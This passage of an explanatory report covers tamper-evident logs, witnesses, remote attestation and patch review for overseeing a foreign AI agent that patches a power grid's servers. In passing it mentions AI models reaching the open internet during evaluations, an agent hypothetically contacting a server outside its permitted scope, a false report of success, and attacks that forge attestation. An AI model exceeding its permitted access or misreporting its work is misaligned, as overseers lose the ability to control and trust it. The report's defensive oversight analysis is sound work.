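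The remedy is to ensure that everyone has the same root. A *witness* is an independent party that countersigns a log's *checkpoints*, which are signed statements of the log's size and root at a given moment. According to Transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs, a witness signs a new checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with those the witness has already signed. A witness that has signed for the log with the failed restart will refuse to sign for the other log, because no consistency proof can connect the two. Readers can reject any root that lacks enough countersignatures.

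This protects two readers only if they rely on some of the same witnesses. If the regulator accepted only European witnesses and the vendor only American ones, a dishonest log operator could show each group a different version of the log, and no witness would see both.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest system built on these methods, Certificate Transparency, protects the web. A site proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, and many certificate authorities can issue one. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. A browser can refuse any certificate without one, as Chrome has done for new certificates since 2018. The owner of a site can watch the logs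 for certificates that it never requested and have them revoked. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates.

Merkle-tree logs already work at a far larger scale than any agent needs, among organisations that have no particular reason to trust one another. But a power grid's log cannot be public, so far fewer people could notice a strange entry.

Browsers can also enforce logging, because they refuse unlogged certificates. A certificate authority therefore has to log every certificate that it wants people to use. The grid operator can't enforce logging this way, because a script that reads a password file on server 212 doesn't have to present anything afterwards that the operator could refuse. Jing's system comes closest to this kind of enforcement, since it usually refuses to act when one of its parts fails, but it covers only actions that pass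 through it.

In the original design, the signed timestamp is only a promise to add the certificate to the log. In more recent transparency logs, according to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, users check the inclusion proof itself and are better protected against split views. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) proposes making public logging part of the certificate.

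### Signed statements about patches

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a more general version of the idea as a standard called SCITT (supply chain integrity, transparency and trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) compares SCITT to using a notary. A software maker signs a statement about a product and sends it to a *transparency service*. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own published rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a *receipt*, which contains an inclusion proof.

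Their examples of statements include vulnerability scan results, release approvals and patch logs, all of which the grid operator will have after the three days. The vendor could sign a statement that its agent wrote the patch with a particular hash for server 212. If that patch proved faulty a year later, the vendor could not plausibly deny having supplied it. The operator could check the receipt without contacting the service, so the proof could still be verified after an order like the one in June that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

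If a description of a patch for a power grid is too sensitive to send to an outside service, the signer can register only a hash of it. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who analyses the records may still be able to work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its software. Anyone who knew that the records concerned a grid might learn when its operator was patching.

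A receipt proves only that a particular party signed a statement and that the service logged it, not that the statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that signers can lie, make mistakes, or register some statements and withhold others. They advise users to reject any statement that has no receipt from a service they trust. An operator could apply that rule to patches, because it can refuse to install them.

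The standard is new. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which specifies how other software should communicate with a transparency service, was still a draft in May. A host that wants to use SCITT this winter might have to accept one supplier's version of the interface.

### Logs designed for AI agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes the most thoroughly measured design for agents. The system records eight things about each action: what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved the action, the exact command, its effects, the material the agent had consulted, the software versions involved, and which other agent, if any, had delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because vendors may forbid customers to log it.

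The recorder chains the entries, groups them into batches, usually of 100, and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. It then publishes a 32-byte summary of each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers so that no single party can secretly rewrite it. The entries stay with the operator, who can encrypt each one under a separate key and show an auditor some of them without exposing the rest. But anyone who obtains the key to a whole batch, for instance through a court order, can read everything in it.

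Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten different positions and added the protections one at a time. There were no false alarms. The detection rates were:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
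| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last entry because no later entry's hash depended on it. Nothing on the operator's own machine could reveal a second version of the log, since each version was internally consistent. Most of these results follow from how hashes work, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The tests also assume that some evidence survives outside the compromised machine. Without an outside copy, an intruder could still delete the newest entries undetected.

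Recording an event typically took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and triggered a signature. The grid operator's 20,000 tool calls over three days would therefore need about seven seconds of computing and ten megabytes of storage. These timings also came from artificial events, but Bindschaedler and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replayed 38 real actions by a coding agent.

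At the assumed prices, the blockchain fees for publishing the 200 batches would be about 46 cents on a cheap secondary network and nearly $1,400 on Ethereum, one of the main blockchains. With one tool call every 13 seconds, a batch of 100 takes about 22 minutes to fill, and until then an intruder could rewrite its entries without contradicting anything published. Batches of ten would shorten this to about two minutes and cost ten times as much, which is still under five dollars on the cheap network.

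*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) focuses more on the decisions around a model than on its individual actions. The paper's log records which version an organisation chose, how it tested and configured the model, when it put the model into service, and who approved each step or waived a rule. The log could show an operator whether the vendor had replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 during a contract and whether anyone had agreed to the change. For the model's day-to-day use, the log stores mainly hashes of requests and responses.

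Ojewale and colleagues' software is a small demonstration that links log entries in a hash chain. The design offers signatures for each organisation, outside timestamps and a shared ledger as options. They expect the overhead to be modest, but they report no overhead measurements or tampering tests. They also write that an auditor can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has shortened the log, but this works only if the auditor has a later hash from another source.

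Other designs differ mainly in what they seal. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs the record of a complete agent session, adds a timestamp from a trusted authority and keeps a separate Merkle log for each customer. It uses a signature format from tools that track how companies build software, which are designed for a fixed sequence of steps that an agent's work seldom follows. *Right to History* applies Certificate Transparency's design to agents' actions at the operating-system level. *aiAuthZ* lets an operator make the sensitive contents of old entries unreadable while keeping the chain checkable, so an operator could remove a database password from the log and still prove that the agent had acted.

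### Keys and witnesses between two states

A signature on the gateway's log proves that the holder of the signing key produced it. If the operator holds the key, the vendor still has to trust the operator not to alter an entry before signing it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that outsiders have to trust the organisation behind any log it runs for itself, even though such a log can be tamper-evident.

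Giving separate keys to different parties can leave less to dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that whoever approves an action sign the approval cryptographically instead of just being named in the log. On server 212, a forger would then need the engineer's key to fake the engineer's approval. The SCITT standard requires signers and transparency services to guard their keys, use each for one purpose, and replace them regularly. If somebody steals a service's key, the service can return to the last state before the theft and issue new receipts from there. Special hardware can make keys harder to steal, and Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) discusses such protection for witnesses.

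The operator and the vendor also need somewhere outside their own control to record the log's root. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the options:

| Where the root is recorded | Whom both sides have to trust | What they have to agree on in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the operator | The operator | Does not apply |
| In a signed summary | The holder of the signing key | Whose key counts |
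| In a transparency log | The log's operator | Which log |
| With a timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority |
| On a public blockchain | Nobody in particular, as long as the network keeps running | Nothing about where to record it |

The blockchain's advantage is that two parties can use it without agreeing on a neutral third party. But a host and a vendor have to sign a contract anyway, and they can name one there. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for partners who have agreed on an auditor. For a national grid, either looks like a better choice than a blockchain, and avoids cryptocurrency fees. With a blockchain, the operator would also still have to store the log entries, because the published root is useless without them.

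These designs describe the role of a witness, but none names an institution that could fill it between two governments. In an August draft hosted by the IETF (2026), the operator keeps the log itself, and an outside witness checks each checkpoint, then stores or countersigns it. A SCITT transparency service could serve as the witness. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a neutral party run a ledger for several organisations, each signing its own entries.

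Such a witness would need to see only checkpoints, which contain the log's size and root but no entries, so it would learn roughly how busy the agent had been and nothing about the grid. This should make a foreign institution easier to accept as the witness. A harder problem is that every institution is subject to some government, which could order it to stop witnessing. The SCITT standard allows a signer to register the same statement with several services, so a host and a vendor could use one in each of their countries and a third elsewhere.

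The operator and the vendor can also use their logs to detect tampering by each other. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines exchange the latest hashes of their logs and write them into their own chains. If the operator and the vendor did this every hour, the vendor could not later rewrite the transcript without contradicting a hash in the operator's log, and the same would apply to the operator. Neither would have to show the other any log entries during the work.

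### False entries and missing ones

Once an entry is in the log and its hash is out of a tamperer's reach, all these methods can expose later changes to the entry. They cannot show whether the entry was true when it was written. For example, a sealed harness log would preserve the script's false report of success on server 212.

They also cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. It can detect a missing batch, but not an event that never reached it.

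*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that better cryptography would not help detect what the harness leaves out of its log. In one version of the grid operator's three days, the agent stays on the 400 permitted servers. In another, it also contacts the 401st, and the harness doesn't log it. The harness produces the same entries, signatures and roots in both versions, and every cryptographic proof is valid, so nobody who examines only that log can tell which version happened.

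It is therefore easier to show from the log that the agent exceeded its scope than that it stayed within it. One authentic entry for the 401st server, together with a complete list of what the operator had permitted, is enough to show a violation. To show that the agent stayed within its scope, the operator needs independent records that would have captured any violation, such as those from the gateway and the network equipment.

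Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running. An outsider could then check that the gateway was an unmodified, published version, instead of taking the operator's word that nobody had switched off its logging.

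## Checking which software and model ran, and where

The last of the grid operator's five questions was whether the agreed software and model did the work. The operator can inspect the harness, which runs on its own network, but the model runs on a computer abroad that the operator has never seen. The main way to check such a computer is *remote attestation*, in which its hardware signs a statement of which software it is running and a distant party verifies the statement. This works better for ordinary software than for AI models. Since October 2025, researchers have also shown several times that whoever controls the computer can forge the evidence.

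### One exchange from start to finish

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334) defines the usual terms. The IETF published it as an informational document, not a standard. The *attester* is the computer being checked. A *verifier* assesses its evidence, and a *relying party* uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the computer. An *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the hardware can reliably measure software and sign the result. Someone must also supply *reference values*, the measurements that approved software should produce.

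In the example, the attester is the vendor's server and the relying party is the operator's harness, which has to decide whether to send the server anything. Suppose the national cybersecurity agency runs the verifier. With invented and shortened numbers, the exchange could go like this:

1. Before the job, the vendor publishes the server's software. The agency examines it, computes its hash, 4be7, and stores this as the reference value.
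2. When the server starts, a small program built into the hardware hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the software that runs the model. The hardware stores these hashes, called *measurements*.
3. The harness asks to connect, and the verifier sends the server a *nonce*, a random number for this occasion only, such as 8052.
4. The server's security hardware puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip.
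5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the report contains 8052, and compares the measurement with 4be7.
6. If everything matches, the verifier sends the harness a signed approval, and the harness sends the agent's first instructions. If the measurement is 91c0, the harness refuses to connect.

Without the nonce, the server could send a genuine report from the week before. But the nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report after the verifier asked for it. The measurement may date from when the server started, and the server's state can change a moment after the signature. Birkholz and colleagues accept this and aim only for evidence recent enough for the verifier's purpose. For a three-day job, one check on the first morning would probably not be enough.

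Remote attestation can also protect the operator's own equipment. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a power grid in which devices accept commands only from software that has passed the check. Server 212 could likewise reject commands from a harness modified overnight.

A matching measurement identifies the software but does not establish that it behaves acceptably. As far as anyone knows, the four Anthropic models that reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations were the genuine models running on the intended software, so attestation would have approved all four.

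### Protected environments on processors and AI chips

A signed measurement is of little use if the server's administrator can change the software in memory afterwards. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that shields running software from the machine's owner. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the operating system cannot read the environment's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce signed proof of the code it is running. The industry calls this approach *confidential computing*.

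Cloud companies usually divide each server into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A control program called the *hypervisor* manages them and can normally read everything in their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has, making it a *confidential virtual machine*. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, earlier designs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed purpose-built software. Confidential virtual machines can run almost any existing program, which makes them practical for AI.

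Large models do most of their calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips from the main processor. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU starts in a confidential state and that the hardware encrypts data moving between the GPU and the main processor, or between GPUs. The verifier needs one report on the virtual machine and another on the GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after both pass.

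Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the GPU signs its reports with a private key, which the company fixes in each chip during manufacture and no software can read. Nvidia also runs an attestation service that compares the reports with known-good values. After a successful check, the model's owner can send the virtual machine the key that decrypts the model. The check normally happens once, at startup, so it does not delay later requests.

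When NVIDIA tested a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in 14 configurations, encryption reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of just under 4%. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, which is close to the best case in these tests. The slowdown is still small enough that speed is no longer a good reason for a vendor to refuse encryption.

The GPU's protection depends on the processor's. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that Nvidia's design inherits the security assumptions of Intel TDX and AMD SEV. A host government therefore has to trust at least two manufacturers, and often relies on one of them as the verifier too. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers an encrypted service for running its models and, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, uses Intel's attestation service as the verifier. If the server also has an Intel processor,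 Intel both vouches for the hardware and assesses its evidence. A government could run its own verifier, but it would still need the manufacturer's certificates to check the signatures.

### Connecting a measurement to published software

A hash such as 4be7 is useful only if somebody knows what the software behind it does. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which since 2024 has handled AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is the best-known system that links hashes to known software. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every version it puts into service and to list each one in a tamper-evident transparency log. Apple's devices send data only to servers that can attest to running software on that list.

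If Apple secretly installed a different version, devices would not connect to it because that version's measurement would be missing from the log. If Apple logged the version, outside researchers could examine it. Browsers similarly reject web certificates that have not been logged.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets two further requirements that would matter to a government. Apple's staff must have no special access that bypasses the privacy protections, even while repairing a serious fault. An attacker must also be unable to target particular users. A vendor that could send one government's requests to specially prepared servers could spy on that government without affecting anyone else.

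In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, an append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the system. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent companies, so a forger would have to defeat all of them. Apple also does not rely on confidential computing alone, and holds that outsiders should be able to inspect all the software on the server, from the firmware up. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

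This is more than any vendor of a frontier model has published about a working service. But Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. Its servers also keep no user data after answering a request, which is good for privacy but means that a host using a similar service could not get a transcript from the vendor afterwards. The host's own log might be the only record.

A 2025 paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs describes a design in which the vendor stores the model's weights in encrypted form, and a separate key server releases the decryption key only to an environment that has passed attestation. All parties can read the source code of the program inside the environment and use reproducible builds to check that the running version matches it. The paper covers how to build such a system and the risks involved, but does not announce one for customers. In practice, Anthropic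 has moved towards keeping more data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company's 30-day retention rule covers business customers of Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5.

In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Customers' text stays on infrastructure they control, or OpenAI stores it encrypted under keys that only the customer has. Automated systems look for misuse across several interactions and send OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of any problem. This could keep the operator's network maps away from the vendor's employees. But the announcement does not mention attestation, so a customer would have to trust OpenAI about which software processed the text.

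OpenAI is working on this problem. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 conference talk by Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, presents remote attestation as one way to give customers stronger guarantees than a written policy can. The talk lists software updates and incidents among the unsolved difficulties. Each update changes the measurement, so somebody has to examine the new version before the verifier can accept it. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70%. A host signing a contract this winter can ask for attestation, but the vendor probably does not sell it yet.

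### Whether the declared model answered

Even a successful check of the vendor's server may not identify the model. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program in the protected environment is a general-purpose loader that decrypts and runs whatever weights it receives. Because the loader doesn't need to change between models, its measurement could be identical whether it was running Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1.

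To show which model ran, the evidence has to cover the model's weights as well as the software, for instance by including a hash of the weights. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a way to attest to properties of large generative models using Intel TDX and Nvidia's H100 GPUs. It assumes that the hardware works as described and does not cover physical attacks.

If the hash of the secret weights was the same in the spring tests and on the three days in autumn, the operator knows that the weights it tested were the ones that ran on those days. It can't learn from the hash what the model is like.

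Other checks use the model's answers. In 2024 three Stanford researchers, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compared answers from commercial services with answers from reference copies of the same models, using a statistical test of whether both sets could have come from the same source. With about ten answers to each question, the test typically detected a modified model 77.4% of the time. They applied it to 31 services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. A provider may compress a model to save money or adjust it for other reasons, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean anyone was cheating.

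The grid operator has no reference copy of a closed model, but it could compare the model's answers in autumn with those it recorded in the spring. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the model, a hidden instruction or a safety filter. The test covers only the questions the operator asks, and it cannot establish which model generated the tool call for server 212.

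A checker with its own copy of the weights can do better by repeating the calculation. Even two honest runs may differ slightly, because different chips round numbers differently. Token-DiFR, a method published in November 2025, allows for this by giving both runs the same random choices and measuring how far the vendor's output differs from the expected output. With 300 tokens of output, it could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. The vendor does no extra computing, but the checker has to run the model again. For a closed model, the checker would have to be the vendor or a third party it trusts with the weights.

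A *zero-knowledge proof* would show mathematically that an answer came from a calculation with particular weights, without revealing anything about those weights. It also wouldn't require anyone to trust a chip manufacturer. However, MIRI estimates that making these proofs slows a model down by several orders of magnitude.

The 2024 zkLLM paper reported that its system could prove a calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for all 20,000 of the agent's tool calls would take nearly seven months on one machine. Proofs for the largest models, which have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, would take far longer. Newer systems may well be faster, but no vendor appears to offer such proofs for a frontier model.

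Attestation is therefore the only one of these methods that could plausibly cover every answer from a closed frontier model with reasonable overhead. Based on the Nvidia figures, it appears to reduce throughput by a few per cent, whereas producing a proof slows the computation by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Forged reports and the companies behind the chips

Attestation starts from a *root of trust*, a component that the verifier has to trust because nothing else can check it. Here it is the hardware that makes the first measurement, together with the key that signs the report. Three American companies, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, supply most of these components for AI servers. If a manufacturer lost control of its keys or vouched for a false key, the verifier couldn't tell a forged report from a genuine one.

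A European host that worries about American orders to its AI vendor therefore has some reason to worry about the chipmakers too, although no government is publicly known to have given them such an order. Apple's requirement for two independent companies helps against a thief or a design flaw, but less against a government, because Google, Intel and Nvidia are all under US jurisdiction.

Researchers have meanwhile found ways to defeat attestation without any help from the manufacturers. These were the main laboratory demonstrations with a name:

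| Attack | Made public | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access to the server | Reads secrets from Intel and AMD environments and breaks attestation of Nvidia GPUs |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the server's firmware and hypervisor | Forged reports from AMD processors |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the server's software and a brief physical visit | Forged reports from Intel TDX |
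| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the server's firmware and hypervisor | Forged reports from AMD processors |

Nvidia is affected because its GPU attestation depends on the processor. According to the TEE.fail researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, Nvidia's system uses a confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, so breaking the virtual machine's protection also breaks the GPU's attestation.

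Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's earlier statement to that effect unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that AMD plans no mitigations. An update could not easily solve the problem. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing TEE.fail and a similar earlier attack would require changing the encryption hardware inside the processor.

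The manufacturers reasonably argue that guards and locked doors make such attacks harder, and *TEE Anchor* agrees that well-protected data centres are more resistant. But a host uses attestation because it does not want to depend on the company that employs the guards. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists people who might get physical access, including rogue technicians, someone who tampers with equipment during delivery, and authorities that compel a data centre to let them in. The parts for the device used in the attack cost $159. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that an attacker could then make their own virtual machine pass as a trusted one. In the example, the operator's harness would approve the connection and send its data to software that nobody had examined.

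Fabricked and Mior don't require anyone to open the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that Fabricked worked every time. AMD's security model assumes that a cloud company might tamper with the firmware, so AMD accepted that it had to fix the flaw. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) shows that AMD released fixes for its server processors in November and December 2025, roughly four months before the flaw became public.

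*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August and plans to give server makers a further update in December. The researchers tested the attack on only one recent processor, but think two older generations may also be vulnerable. Until the updates reach the servers, a verifier should be cautious about reports from those servers.

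The attestation report also contains the version of the chip's security firmware, so a verifier can reject machines that have not installed a fix. AMD publishes the minimum values to accept. But this check is unreliable on the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted a root secret from the chip using software alone, and an attacker with that secret can sign a report for a firmware version that the machine isn't running. A host could reasonably refuse to accept that generation of processor.

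A flaw in the connection can mislead the operator even if every chip is sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A customer could verify a genuine server and still send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

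SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol's focus on what software a server is running rather than where the server is. Identical software normally produces the same measurements in Virginia and in Frankfurt. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) offers a way to assure customers which data centre a confidential virtual machine is running in. Birkholz and colleagues mention that organisations with their own equipment can take the simpler precaution of accepting evidence only from machines they have vouched for themselves.

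### Three places to run the model

Someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation, so the server's location affects how much the grid operator can trust a valid report. The operator could use a model hosted in the vendor's cloud, in a commercial data centre in its own country, or on its own machines. In the table, "protection" means a trusted execution environment that works as intended.

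| | Vendor's cloud abroad | Data centre in the host's territory | Host's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has physical access | The staff of the vendor or its cloud provider | The data centre's staff, and national authorities with a legal right to enter | The host's staff |
| Who can see the host's data | The vendor, and perhaps its cloud provider, unless protection prevents it | The vendor and the data centre company, unless protection prevents it | The host, and the vendor if the software sends data back |
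| Who can copy the weights | The vendor, which already has them, and the cloud provider if protection fails | The data centre company if protection fails | The host if protection fails, or if the weights are open |
| Who can switch the service off | The vendor, the cloud provider and their governments | The data centre company, the vendor and both governments | The host, and the vendor if it controls the decryption key |

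The operator depends on attestation most in the vendor's cloud, where it is least able to protect it because it cannot inspect the building or find out who has opened a server. Protecting attestation also would not keep the service running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a cloud provider normally keeps an administration interface that can shut services down, copy them or change their settings, even if its staff cannot read the data inside.

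Moving the model to a data centre in the host country lets national inspectors examine the servers and check them for added hardware. The EU Data Act would cover data stored there, but an American company running the building could still be subject to American orders. Even with the model hosted locally, the vendor can keep remote control of the service.

When the model runs on the host's own machines, the vendor is the one that needs attestation. Before its key server releases the key that decrypts the weights, the vendor has to confirm that the operator's computer will run only the approved software and will not copy the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list deployment on customers' premises as a possible use of their design. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when a system needs to decrypt the weights.

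With that arrangement, an order like the one in June might not stop a model that was already running, but the vendor could refuse the key the next time the machine restarted. The operator would gain some time, perhaps enough to finish patching a group of servers.

The vendor's risk is greater. The paper cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which recommends confidential computing for dangerous models and calls for environments that resist physical attacks. Intel and AMD state that their products don't protect against some of those attacks, and a host can have months of unsupervised access to a server on its own premises. A vendor that placed the weights of a model like Mythos 5 there would be relying partly on the host's honesty. This is probably one reason a government will find it hard to get the strongest closed models on its own hardware, however good its case.

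Neither side has this problem with an open-weight model. The operator can hash the weights file, compare the result with the developer's published hash, and load the model on a machine that only its own staff can reach. It still has to protect that machine, but it doesn't need a chipmaker's signature to know which model it has loaded.

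## Checking a patch before and after it is installed

The grid operator may never know for certain which model wrote a patch, but it can still check the patch. Engineers can read it line by line and run it on a spare machine. Installing a patch also changes the server, which reading data does not, so they can compare the server before and after. If they keep copies, they can repeat these checks a month later.

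The procedure comes from ordinary software engineering, and most of it is older than AI agents.

### From source code to an approved program

Suppose server 212 also runs a program that the operator's staff wrote to collect readings from substations. The agent finds that an overlong message can crash the program, and writes a 12-line fix.

Engineers start with the *diff*, a list of the lines that the patch adds, removes or alters. They check whether the new lines fix the cause of the flaw and whether the patch changes anything unrelated. Huawei's 2019 repair, for example, included an extra command that switched off other protections. Deciding whether even 12 lines are right may take hours, because the cause of the flaw can be in a different part of the program.

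The agent has probably compiled the program already to test its fix. The operator should set that copy aside and compile the approved source on a machine that neither the agent nor the vendor can reach. A second party, such as the national cybersecurity agency, compiles the same source on its own equipment. With a *reproducible build*, both get identical files with the same hash. If the hashes differ, they find out why before anybody installs the patch.

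The SolarWinds case shows why reviewing source code is not enough. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had altered the American company's network management software while the company was compiling it. SolarWinds signed the altered software as usual, and up to 18,000 customers received it. Anyone who reviewed the developers' source code would have found nothing wrong, but an independent rebuild would have produced a different file from the one SolarWinds shipped.

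Most programs need some preparation before two builds will match. Build tools often insert the date, the name of the folder or a list of files in whatever order the disk returns them, and developers have to fix each of these. Debian, a free operating system, has worked on this since about 2013, and the great majority of its packages now match in tests. Huawei had not prepared, and its British inspectors spent years on the problem, so the operator should prepare its own programs before the agent arrives. Two matching builds can still both be compromised if both parties used the same corrupted compiler. The usual defence is to check the compiler by building it with a different one.

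*Provenance* is a record of how a program was produced. With *in-toto*, a framework that began at New York University, a project's owner signs a list of the permitted steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. A checker can then confirm that the build machine compiled the same source that the engineers reviewed. The method suits patches well because an approved patch goes through a fixed sequence of steps before it is installed.

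*SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grew out of Google's internal practice, grades the build process. The first build level requires provenance, a record of how the software was built. The second requires a hosted build service to sign that record. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's own steps, so that a corrupted build cannot easily forge its record. Server 212 could reject any program without valid provenance, but a bad patch can also have valid provenance, so somebody still has to test it.

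### Testing, installing and comparing

The operator runs the old and new versions on a copy of server 212. It sends each one the message that caused the crash, many variations of that message, and then a day's worth of ordinary readings. The new version should handle the bad messages without crashing and treat the ordinary readings exactly as the old one does. Both tests are necessary because, as *DeepDiff* (2026) points out, a patch could remove a flaw by rejecting all input. The engineers also restart the copy, because a failed restart spoiled the earlier fix on this server.

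Installation then proceeds in stages. If 60 of the 400 servers run the program, the operator might patch server 212 first, ten more the next morning and the remaining 49 that evening. After each stage, it compares the live servers with the approved version. With invented hashes, the result for server 212 could look like this:

| Item | Before | Approved | Found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program file on disk | 3f08 | c71b | c71b |
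| Program running in memory | 3f08 | c71b | 3f08 |
| Settings file | a6d2 | a6d2 | a6d2 |
| User accounts | 14 | 14 | 15 |

The right file is on the disk, but nobody restarted the program, so the old version is still running with its flaw. Somebody has also created an account. The host-side record should show who, and an engineer can then remove or approve the account. This comparison is safer to make from another machine, using a copy of the disk, because a program with full control of server 212 could falsify the results.

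Finally, the operator needs a way to undo the patch, usually by keeping the old program and a full copy of the server from just before the change. It should practise restoring them. Undoing the patch also brings back the flaw it fixed, and may fail if the new version has already converted stored data to a format the old one cannot read.

### How good AI-written patches are

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers had prepared 63 flaws, most of them planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran two reference tools on the same flaws and had experts examine every patch that passed the automatic tests. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Anthropic's Claude Code (38%)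 and 26 of 57 from the other tool (46%).

Among the finalists, the top two teams each got 21% or less of their patches wrong, but two other teams got more than two-thirds wrong. The more accurate systems tended to try several crash-causing inputs, run further random tests after patching, or have a model review the result. Some of the errors would be hard to notice in use. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours along edges. Another removed a command that released memory, so the program would slowly use more and more of it.

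The quality of the tests matters greatly. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a patching system that took part in the same final. Only one of its 33 plausible patches for the planted flaws was wrong, but 10 of 14 were wrong for flaws that the organisers had not planned and had written no careful tests for. The numbers are small, but flaws in an operator's in-house software are probably more like the second group.

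The models of 2025 are now old. In September 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested 11 agents on 213 flaws from 32 real projects written in C and C++. Each agent received the source code, an input that crashed the program and a report of the crash. The researchers then generated related inputs that caused the same crash, and harmless ones to check that the program still gave the right output. They also ran each project's own tests. These results include the three best agents and one older model:

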